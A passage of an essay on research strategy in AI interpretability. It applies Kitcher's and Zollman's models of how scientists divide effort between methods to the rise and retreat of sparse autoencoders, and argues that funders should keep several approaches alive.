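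The example also shows that the more promising method isn't always the better one for the next researcher to work on. If 39 people work on A and nobody works on B, a fortieth person adds 0.4 percentage points by joining A and 0.7 by starting B, although A is twice as promising. If 20 people work on each, one more adds 0.9 points by joining A and 0.3 by joining B. To advise the next researcher, you need to know roughly how many people already work on each method, which Google DeepMind found hard to tell.

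The last column assumes that both methods depend on the same assumption, which has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, the chances of success are $1-e^{-a/20}$ for A and half of $1-e^{-b/20}$ for B. If it is false, both fail. Each method on its own has the same prospects as before, but every person who moves to B now lowers the overall chance of success, because B no longer protects against the main way A can fail.

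Moving people from SAEs to transcoders does little to protect the field if SAEs fail, because both methods assume that a network trained to reproduce a model's activity or computation from a few latents will find the model's own parts. Parameter decomposition and circuits of ordinary neurons offer more protection because they don't depend on that assumption. But they do share another assumption with SAEs, that a model uses only a small part of itself at a time. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complex systems, all these methods could fail together, so some of the field's effort should go to work that doesn't need a detailed account of the model.

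Kitcher noticed that ambition can help to divide researchers sensibly between methods. Suppose each researcher wants the credit for a discovery, and everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Each person's chance then falls as a method becomes more crowded, so a few will prefer the weaker one. In the example with independent methods, 37 people end up on A and 3 on B, and this split achieves about two thirds of the available benefit. The effect depends on newcomers being able to win credit for unfashionable work. If journals, supervisors and funders reward only the leading method, ambition will lead researchers to join it instead.

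### Early agreement and the rush into SAEs

Researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds of success, but real researchers have to estimate them from early results, which can be misleading. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman discusses the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A 1954 study, using a stain that does not show the bacteria well, found none in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

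Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, try the one that looks better and share their results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse method. A run of unlucky results could lead all of them to abandon the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a method works 60% of the time, its rival is known to work 50% of the time, and researchers leave the method if it succeeds in two or fewer of its first five trials. If the whole field relies on the same five trials, there is about a 32% chance that everyone leaves the better method. If four groups each run their own five trials and decide separately, the chance that all four leave is about 1%.

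Zollman found that either slower communication or stubborn researchers could keep both methods in use for long enough. Too much of both stopped the group from agreeing even when the evidence was good, which is why the diversity should be temporary. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when researchers are few, data are scarce or the two methods are nearly equal. Comparisons between kinds of SAE fit this description, since chance often decides which one scores highest, but the gap between prompting and SAE steering in AxBench is too large to fit it.

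Interpretability researchers share results quickly, often in forum posts, and Potts thinks they have behaved much like Zollman's well-connected group. In the ten months to March 2025, people equated interpretability with SAEs, and he often met junior researchers who could not imagine any other approach. In August 2024 he wrote publicly that the convergence "seems premature", because SAEs had no record of success that justified ignoring all other approaches.

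Potts thinks the retreat from SAEs was no better reasoned than the rush to adopt them. He says most negative evaluations had little influence until prominent people within the SAE movement began to say similar things, and then opinion changed shockingly fast. Some people began to doubt interpretability as a whole, which the evidence against one tool did not justify. He thinks a rational field would have spread its effort over several methods from the beginning.

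Potts has a stake in this account, since he works on rival methods and AxBench was one of the evaluations he thinks people undervalued. But others with different views give similar accounts. Garriga-Alonso, who still favours SAEs, attributes much of their popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the large number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring, and he also sees Google DeepMind's announcement as the turning point. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes with tiny models, and that by 2024 and 2025 people were confused and miserable again.

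It was reasonable to take Google DeepMind's announcement seriously, since the team was giving up its own method, but it is a mistake to count the same evidence several times. If Google DeepMind leaves because of five studies, and twenty university groups then leave because Google DeepMind did, there are still only five studies. A funder who treats the twenty-one departures as separate judgements will be far too confident.

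Even correct advice can do harm if everyone takes it at once. In the example with forty people on method A, any one of them would add more by moving to B, but if all forty move, the chance of success drops from 51.9% to 25.9%. Google DeepMind's call for more pragmatic work was about what one additional researcher should do, but hundreds of researchers read it in the same week. Anyone who finds it convincing should therefore check how many others have already acted on it.

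A prominent laboratory's choice also reflects its own circumstances, such as access to frontier models or existing tools for training dictionaries. A student with neither may have better reasons to work on circuits of ordinary neurons than to follow either company's current work. The student can still learn a lot from the companies' published results while ignoring their staffing decisions.

Funders can prevent herding better than laboratories or students can, because they see many applications at once. They could publish rough counts of how many people they support on each method, so that people could base claims about over-investment on evidence. They could also pay two or three small groups to keep working on an unfashionable method until an agreed review date, and ask them to run their own tests before reading other people's conclusions. For SAEs, these groups could use the dictionaries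 that Google DeepMind has already released, so funding them would cost little more than their salaries.
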